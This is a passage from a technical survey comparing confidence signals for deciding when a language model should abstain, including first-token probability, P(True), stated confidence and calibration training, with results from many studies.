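| First-token probability instead of the geometric mean | 0.054 / 0.060 | 0.070 / 0.026 |
| Exact match instead of looser matching to label answers (without TruthfulQA) | 0.181 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.027 |
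| Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own | 0.054 / 0.224 | 0.061 / 0.093 |

Scoring the reference answer is a mistake in a study of abstention, because a deployed system has no reference. It also overstates how well the signal works. Scoring the reference after the original prompt raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference was much more probable when the model had answered correctly (0.460 on average) than when it had not (0.105).

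For abstention, the sensible choice is to read the token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, which a system does automatically if it records them while generating. Kim and Kang tested this with a second set of answers, generated under the short-guess instruction. AUROC was 0.775 when the probabilities were read under that instruction, 0.730 under the prompt asking for a guess and a probability, and 0.573 after the bare question. Changing the prompt also requires a new threshold. Identical answers had mean scores of 0.149 under one prompt and 0.732 under another, so a system using a threshold suited to one would decline nearly everything or almost nothing under the other.

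The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent in base models, which have had no training as assistants. In multiple choice, where even the simpler prompt asked for only a letter, the AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average and the better signal never changed.

These results may explain some of the disagreement in earlier research over whether stated confidence beats token probability. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen probability-based scores in total. The papers fully specified the prompt for eleven of these scores. Six of the eleven came from prompts that did not ask for confidence, and five came from prompts that did.

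### The first token against agreement among samples

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree costs far more than reading one probability distribution. Gabriel and Wang asked how much the extra computation buys. They gave 1,000 PopQA questions and 1,000 TriviaQA questions to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). For each question they computed first-token confidence from one greedy answer, then drew ten samples and measured the share that agreed with the greedy answer, either word for word or in meaning. These are the average AUROCs:

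| Signal | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Word-for-word agreement | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence ranked first in five of the six pairings of model and question set, and was within 0.002 of first in the sixth. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches agreement, while requiring about one eleventh as much generation. Part of its lead may come from ties in the agreement scores, since ten samples allow only eleven levels of agreement.

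The two signals contain much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Answer length explains little of the result. Once Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, the correlation between length and first-token confidence fell to nearly zero on PopQA, though it stayed near −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the models.

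The experiment did not include MSP or P(True), so it doesn't show that the first token is better than the whole answer. Short factual answers also suit the method, because the first token often determines which name follows. The method would work less well when the candidate answers start the same way, as "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" do. It also can't detect false answers that the model gives with high confidence, which post-training appears to make more common.

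### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4 histograms above cover only one closed model. Later work on open models looks at the stages of post-training separately. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The next is often preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this.

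*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base, fine-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was the least well calibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's training objective, which does not reward calibrated probabilities as ordinary training on text does.

Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama-3.1-8B, through its successive versions. They asked each version 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted the answers whose geometric mean was at least 0.95. Adding their shares of correct and wrong answers gives the coverage and risk of a fixed threshold at 0.95:

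| Version | Correct, at least 0.95 | Wrong, at least 0.95 | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 6.8% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 14.4% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 24.1% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 28.5% | 13% |

Answers stayed at about three tokens, so length does not explain the rise. Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but four times as many answers also passed the same threshold. A developer who kept the old threshold after an update would get three times the risk, while one who set a new threshold might see a much smaller increase. The counts don't show whether the ranking of answers got worse. The paper's tables also disagree on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy, so its exact figures need confirmation.

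### Why reasoning pushes the answer towards probability 1

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If r stands for a chain of reasoning and a for an answer, the model's overall probability of giving a is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

The token score after one chain is only p(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given the question and that chain, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model will write. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 12 and 40% that it is 15, and the model then repeats its conclusion with probability 0.99. The score is 0.99 for either answer, although the model answers 12 only about 60% of the time and 15 about 40% of the time.

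When a model reasons before answering, settling on an answer can raise that answer's probability even if it is wrong. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. They studied open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. In one example, a model read a length as 3 inches when the true value was 2, and its probability for the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning settled on it. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made MSP, perplexity and token entropy worse at ranking their answers. Experiments that masked parts of the reasoning supported implicit answer conditioning as the explanation. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length did not cause the rise in confidence. Agreement among samples did not get worse in this way, as expected, because each sample comes with a new chain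 of reasoning.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports an extreme case, also in a model that answers questions about images. After the model reasoned, the entropy of its answer had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance. A signal from the reasoning chain still worked, with 93.8% accuracy at 62.7% coverage. But answer entropy worked better in the version of the model that answered directly, with 96.7% accuracy at 63.0% coverage.

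A model often settles on its answer long before its reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. On mathematics problems, this probability usually jumped from its level without reasoning to its final level at a single sentence. One Gemma model often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

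### Scoring the reasoning instead

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends ignoring the final answer and scoring the reasoning tokens. But this brings back the problem of length. DeepConf, a method for choosing among reasoning chains, averages confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest window. A longer chain has more windows, and so more chances of a low one. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines 8,000 chains from a small open model on two mathematics benchmarks and concludes that the score largely measures chain length, which predicts correctness on its own.

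The useful part of a chain also depends on how the model was trained. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned by fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, one by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, and one by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them. At each position they computed

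$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v),$$

which is larger when the distribution is more peaked. With two candidates, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.20 and an even split gives 0.69. The score measures how concentrated the model's options are, and it ignores which token the model wrote.

Li and colleagues used this score, computed before the model did any reasoning, to predict whether a majority vote over its sampled answers would be correct. The average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after fine-tuning, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The result after reinforcement learning is worse than chance, so declining the questions on which that model was least confident would discard mostly solvable ones. Its AUROC was even lower, 0.255, on MATH500, the largest of the benchmarks with 500 problems, so small samples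 don't explain the result.

Li and colleagues scored complete chains of reasoning, kept the 10% with the highest average score, and took a majority vote among them. Compared with a vote over all chains, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the fine-tuned model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled model. In the distilled model, confidence became higher in wrong chains than in correct ones in the later part of the reasoning. Using only the first 60% of each chain raised that model's accuracy to 55.0%, still below the vote over all chains.

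These last experiments test how well scores pick the best of several answers to one question, but deciding when to abstain requires scores that can be compared across questions. They also cover only one 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. Still, they give developers reason to check after every round of training that higher reasoning-based scores still go with better answers. If the relationship has reversed, a threshold on the score would withhold the better answers.

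## P(True): the model's probability that its own answer is right

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write a particular answer. A developer can also show the finished answer to the same model and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues named the resulting score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option (A).

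### From two labels to a decision

As with the letters in multiple choice, implementations often rescale the two label probabilities to add up to 1. If ℓ is the log-probability of a label after the prompt, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{\exp \ell_{\text{True}}}{\exp \ell_{\text{True}} + \exp \ell_{\text{False}}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})\bigr)}.$$

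Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and then gives "True" a log-probability of −0.36 and "False" one of −1.61. The probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, with 0.10 left over for other tokens. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a P(True) of 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would return the answer, but it would decline if it used the unscaled 0.70.

The second form of the equation depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, which is 1.25 here. If a bias towards "True" adds the same amount to every gap, all the model's scores rise but their order stays the same. The bias harms calibration and shifts the right threshold, but it does not affect discrimination.

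"True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space are different tokens, so Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of such variants before rescaling. If a program can read only the 20 most probable tokens, one label may be missing. In that case, *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) uses the probability of "True" as it stands, or one minus the probability of "False". If no token probabilities are available, a developer can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes this version, which produces many ties, as agreement among samples does.

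P(True) can give both "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a high score, so it avoids the wording problem of token probabilities. Like stated confidence, it comes from asking the model about its answer, but it uses the probabilities behind the reply instead of the written text, so two answers rarely get the same score. Unlike a probe, P(True) needs no training. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a separate predictor of whether the model knows the answer, which looks only at the question. P(True) requires a second pass through the model for each answer, though the model has to produce only one token. For longer texts, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking about each claim separately.

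### Worked examples and rival answers in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues used a few-shot prompt that put 20 solved examples before the question, each with a proposed answer and the correct verdict. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Without them, P(True) was usually close to 0.5, although on arithmetic nearly every answer, right or wrong, scored above 0.5. A constant bias towards one label would produce this pattern, since examples could correct the bias without reordering the answers. A developer who sets the threshold on held-out questions therefore probably loses little by leaving the examples out.

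The 20 examples came from the same question set as the test, so the good calibration was in-distribution and relied on some labelled data. The prompt without them still contained six fixed examples written by hand, and was the first prompt the team tried.

Another variant shows the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The model must then judge whether "James Monroe" is true. Showing five samples helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on code and mathematical word problems, where answers are long.

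Rival answers may help for two reasons. First, comparing candidates may be easier than judging one alone. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, even though the other options were unchanged. A model that gives Monroe a fair chance of being right in isolation may rate him lower next to Jefferson. Second, the model can see from the list how often each answer came up, which is the information sampling consistency uses. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. This version requires several extra generations per question, so P(True) loses much of its computational advantage over agreement among samples.

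Researchers also vary the labels. Zhang et al. and Phalod use "True" and "False" instead of letters, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses the probability of "Yes". Changing the labels, like any other change to the prompt, requires a new threshold.

### The original results

Kadavath and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested four of the company's models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The main tasks were answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), doing arithmetic, guessing a missing word in a passage (Lambada), solving school-level math word problems (GSM8k) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval).

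"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested the True/False format on answers from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them right and half wrong. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except for some overconfidence at the extremes. Judging its own samples was harder, but its answers with P(True) above 0.5 were still correct far more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Including both 20 examples and alternative answers in the prompt gave the best Brier score on every task.

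Brier scores are a poor guide to the effect of size here because the smallest models got almost every programming problem wrong. If 1% of answers are correct, a constant score of 0 has a Brier score of 0.01 without separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison using a cut-off of 0.5 is also imperfect because coverage can differ between models. Vashurin and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that P(True) beats MSP in models of at least 70 billion parameters, but the paper's largest model had 52 billion.

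These were mostly base models. In a brief test on a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. In the Canberra example, that temperature would reduce the gap from 1.25 to 0.5 and P(True) from 0.78 to 0.62.

### Results from 2026

Phalod tested five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice sets, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions. Each model chose the option with the highest average token log-probability. The baseline signal was that option's share after turning the averages into probabilities over all the options. These are some of the AUROCs on the same answers:

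| Model | Questions | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, P(True) cut AURC to 0.143, from 0.364 with average log-probability. The gain is partly due to the weakness of that baseline, which was barely better than chance. Summing the log-probabilities gave a stronger baseline that often beat P(True) on TruthfulQA, but the sum was also used to select answers, so the two methods weren't scored on the same ones. Rewording the prompt to present the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

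Model size alone doesn't explain the results. The DeepSeek model is the largest of the five, yet its P(True) was worse than the baseline on both question sets. DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before answering, but Phalod read the label probabilities straight after the prompt, before the model could reason. The experiment therefore can't show how well the model would judge answers after reasoning.

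On open questions, Zhang and colleagues found that P(True) did better than token probability but worse than semantic entropy, on average over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its practical effect varied widely. When Llama-3.1-8B declined the tenth of TriviaQA questions with the lowest P(True), 47% of the withheld answers were wrong. The published figures imply that 19% of all its answers were wrong, so P(True) picked out errors at more than twice the rate of random selection. Withholding those answers reduced the error rate among the rest by only three points, to 16%. With Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, 88% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with an implied 80% of all answers. Even after the system declined four questions in five, about 48% of the remaining answers were wrong.

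Further training can also weaken the signal. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions correctly, but P(True) often became clearly worse at ranking its answers, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For the two Qwen models in the study, most changes were small.

### Can a model recognize its own mistakes?

The main objection to P(True) is that the same weights produce the answer and judge it. A model trained on text in which Sydney is often named as the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" and then put a high probability on "True". P(True) would catch an error where sampling happened to produce an answer the model normally rates as unlikely, but not a false belief the model holds consistently. Phalod's weak results on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are consistent with this, though he cautions that the two question sets differ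 in too many ways to isolate the cause.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests the objection more directly, on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote each answer. The analysis adjusted for differences in how readily judges accept answers and how hard each model's mistakes are to spot. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

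The adjustment matters because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to detect. Kadavath and colleagues had their models judge each other's samples and found that answers from smaller models were always easier to classify. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Those errors may simply have been hard to find, so Gemini's failure to catch its own isn't clear support for the objection.

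P(True) can be useful even when it is high for many wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and P(True) is above the threshold for 54 of the right answers and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. If the system gives only those 78 answers, its risk is 31% instead of 40%. But if some of the 24 mistakes score as high as the highest-scoring correct answers, no threshold can remove every mistake without also rejecting every correct answer.

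The usual reply to the objection is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The model only has to choose between two labels instead of finding the right name among everything it could write, much as people may recognize a name they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

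GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither answer correctly nor judge whether an answer was correct. For somewhat better documented facts, they could judge an answer but not give the correct one, and for the best documented facts they could do both. P(True) should help most in the middle group and least on very obscure questions, where a model is also likely to make the most mistakes.

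This evidence supports the reply only in part. Davidson and colleagues chose the false statements themselves, whereas P(True) must detect errors that were plausible enough for the model to write itself. A plausible error, such as London as the capital of France, is harder to reject than an absurd one. Their models could also reason before giving a verdict, which the usual form of P(True) does not allow. One of their experiments supports the objection. After further training replaced the answer to an invented fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as true. No training text had stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news rarely does so either. A high P(True) is thus weak evidence that an answer is up to date.

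Checking a calculation differs from checking a fact because the model can work through the steps again without recalling anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and that the skill carried over to another model's solutions. Some failures of self-judgement in reasoning tasks therefore come from a lack of practice. However, this remedy requires training, and the result gives no reason to expect a model to detect a false fact that it has learned as true.

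## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Unlike P(True), stated confidence needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. For example, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of making models abstain, couldn't test token probabilities on GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, showed models their own answers and asked for such a rating. In a separate test, the models picked one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covers a tenth of the scale, so "Highly likely" means 80% to 90% and counts as 0.85. Other prompts ask for several guesses with a probability for each, which makes the model consider alternatives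 before it rates its first choice.

A model can rank the same answers differently when it states its confidence in words rather than numbers. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between Kumaran's verbal labels and numbers ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. A developer who changes the format therefore needs to retest the signal as well as reset the threshold.

Models write from left to right, so a confidence score given after the answer can take that answer into account, while one given before it can only reflect how hard the question looks. Asking for the score first lets the system avoid generating an answer it would withhold. Asking for both in one prompt adds only a few tokens, but Kim and Kang found that it changes the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

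Some replies contain no usable confidence number. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Kumaran got valid confidence numbers for 307 answers from Gemma 3 27B and 296 from Gemma 4 31B, two open models from Google. A system that declined whenever the number was missing could answer at most about 60% of these questions.

Early findings differed on how far to trust a model's stated confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems and found that it stayed moderately well calibrated when the type of problem changed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that, without special training, chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong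 et al., 2024) found that models tended to be overconfident, with most of their stated confidence values between 80% and 100%.

### Too few usable thresholds

Stated confidence is hard to use for abstention when many answers share the same high number. Overconfidence alone wouldn't matter, since a developer could set a higher threshold. Of Gemma 4's 296 valid confidence numbers on MMLU-Pro, 292 were exactly 100, although only 60% of the 296 answers were correct. A threshold of 100 would decline four answers and leave the risk at about 40%, and no other threshold could do better.

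Less extreme cases also restrict the developer's options. Suppose a model states a confidence of 100 for 40% of its answers, 95 for another 35% and lower numbers for the rest. If the risk is 8% at a threshold of 100 and 14% at a threshold of 95, a developer with a 10% target has to accept 40% coverage. A signal with more distinct values might have met the target at 55% coverage.

Averaging several stated numbers can separate tied answers, but it multiplies the computation needed. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead weight the possible digits, but this requires token probabilities, and the main advantage of stated confidence is that it works without them.

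### Predicting commitment better than correctness

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, tested whether stated confidence measures correctness at all. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions to which Kumaran added four options each. In a separate call, each model rated its confidence in its answer, with no hint that it could later withdraw the answer. In a third call, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which would show it to a user, or abstain. Kumaran urged caution in the prompt for this last step and warned that some questions had no correct option.

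Kumaran compared the stated ratings with the probability of the chosen option, after fitting a temperature on separate questions to calibrate it. Each signal has two AUROCs, one for separating correct answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model committed to from answers it withdrew. The table gives both for SimpleQA, with correctness first:

| Model | Stated label | Stated number | Token probability |
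|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 / 0.786 | 0.555 / 0.780 | 0.623 / 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 / 0.796 | 0.508 / 0.608 | 0.663 / 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 / 0.707 | 0.606 / 0.842 | 0.742 / 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 / 0.653 | 0.629 / 0.879 | 0.734 / 0.673 |

Over both question sets, labels predicted the decision better than correctness, with a median AUROC gap of 0.13. The median gap was 0.20 for numbers, leaving out Gemma 4's almost constant numbers on MMLU-Pro, and only 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities generally predicted the two outcomes about equally well, but they also predicted the decision better on SimpleQA for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. The AUROC for correctness is what matters for an abstention trigger, and it was higher for token probabilities than for either kind of stated confidence in all eight combinations.

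The gap could arise even if stated confidence is an unreliable estimate of correctness. For example, if a model commits to an answer whenever its stated confidence is at least 0.8, stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly, however often the answers are wrong. To check for this possibility, Kumaran fitted a line that predicted stated confidence from token probabilities and examined the part the line didn't explain. That part predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse procedure, the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence didn't explain predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

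Kumaran's test shows that stated confidence and the later decision to answer or abstain share something unrelated to correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer, but the test can't distinguish this from a mistaken belief about the answer. An honest estimate with random errors would produce the same pattern if the model acted on those errors, because an error that lowers the estimate also makes abstention more likely.

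Kumaran also notes that in some combinations the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that correct answers tended to have lower values. Tied stated values can cause this. If they are all equal, subtracting a multiple of the token probability ranks the answers in exactly the reverse order of their token probability. Gemma 4's results on MMLU-Pro are close to this case, with an AUROC of 0.215 for the remainder and about 0.79 for token probability.

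Gemma 4's internal activations were also better at predicting whether it would abstain than whether its answer was correct. A probe that read them just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, had an AUROC of 0.94 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness. Kumaran then isolated a direction in the activations that varied with stated confidence but not with token probability. Shifting the activations towards low confidence along this direction made the model abstain more often.

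The same gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four question sets, with a median of 0.16. But token probability no longer predicted correctness better than stated confidence, which had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations where both signals were available. For Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the AUROC was 0.62 for stated confidence and 0.55 for token probability. Reasoning often pushes the answer's token probability close to 1, so stated confidence may be the better low-compute signal for these models despite its faults.

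### Evidence that confidence influences abstention

An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models use confidence when deciding to abstain. Its four phases used four models and 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four answer options.

In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded calibrated token probabilities and stated labels. In the second, the models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Its token probability from the first phase was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than their difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about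 77%.

In all four models, stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention, even when the researchers controlled for the other. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. But stated confidence was again worse than token probability at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions where the preference was weak. They then pushed the activations along the resulting direction while the model handled 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

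In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers accounts for 67% of this effect. This nearly restates the result, because under greedy decoding the model abstains exactly when the abstention option is the most probable. The direction also came from the model's preference for answering over abstaining. The intervention therefore shows that this direction can control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents an estimate of correctness. The extra abstentions also removed errors inefficiently, since risk fell only from 46.3% to 40.8% when coverage fell from 93% to 33.5%.

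The two papers also report different AUROCs for GPT-4o's token probabilities, 0.90 in the earlier paper and 0.74 in the later one, although both report the same accuracy of 63.7% on SimpleQA. Token probabilities outperform stated confidence in both papers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Stated confidence combined with payoffs and norms

The I-CALM prompt includes a request for the model's confidence and two reasons to abstain when unsure. The first is a set of stated payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. By Chow's rule, these make answering worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above 0.7. The second is a list of five norms, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess to check whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

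They compared I-CALM with an ordinary threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Coverage | Risk with threshold | Risk with I-CALM | Risk with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% |

With the plain prompt, the models answered at least 96% of the questions. The ordinary threshold reduced risk by 11 to 21 percentage points, so stated confidence can be useful on obscure facts. For Llama-3-8B, it also did better than a threshold on the geometric mean of token probabilities, which left a risk of 60.5%. Gabriel and Wang found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence on PopQA, but they used the first token's probabilities and a different Llama model. The result may therefore depend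 on the prompt or on how the score combines the probabilities.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention quality by 28.7% over the ordinary threshold. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. The 28.7% is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, so most of the improvement comes from Llama, the weakest model.

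In I-CALM, asking the model to state its confidence mainly kept it from abstaining too often. Without that request, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25% and the quality measure fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Risk also fell, from 36% to 26%, but the model gave many fewer correct answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers who can train the model can reward it for stating accurate confidences. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning with the reward

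$$R = h - (q-h)^2,$$

where h is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, and it is then p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 0.6, but only 0.24 if it states 0.95. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues report better calibration without a loss of accuracy, including on question sets outside the training data.

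Calibration training doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of answers. If a model can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, it does best under this reward by stating its average accuracy every time. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a similar failure under a different method, which fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state confidences that matched its recalibrated P(True). Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for almost every answer. On average over the three, the Brier score improved, but AUROC was 0.29 below that of the P(True) values they were trained to match. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values, so the method can work, but discrimination needs to be checked.

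### Leaving the threshold to the model

A system can state the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of comparing the model's stated confidence with a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes this for benchmarks. To follow the rule, the model has to estimate its probability of being right and abstain if that probability is below the threshold.

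The fourth phase of the causal study tested stated confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was too cautious. When its calibrated token probability was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained under the same prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. A stated threshold may therefore work only with wording chosen for a particular model.

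GPT-5 mini also responded poorly to changes in the payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves the break-even probability in I-CALM's scheme from 70% to 99.4%. Yet the share of answers the model gave, among those it would have got right, only went from 90% to 91%, and the share of wrong answers it withheld went from 48% to 47%. When Zong and colleagues instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, declining every question became the best policy, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

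Moon studied compliance in more detail, using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at three stages of post-training each. The prompt gave a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t points, so answering pays only if the probability of being right exceeds t. In a second version, an added line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA:

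| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

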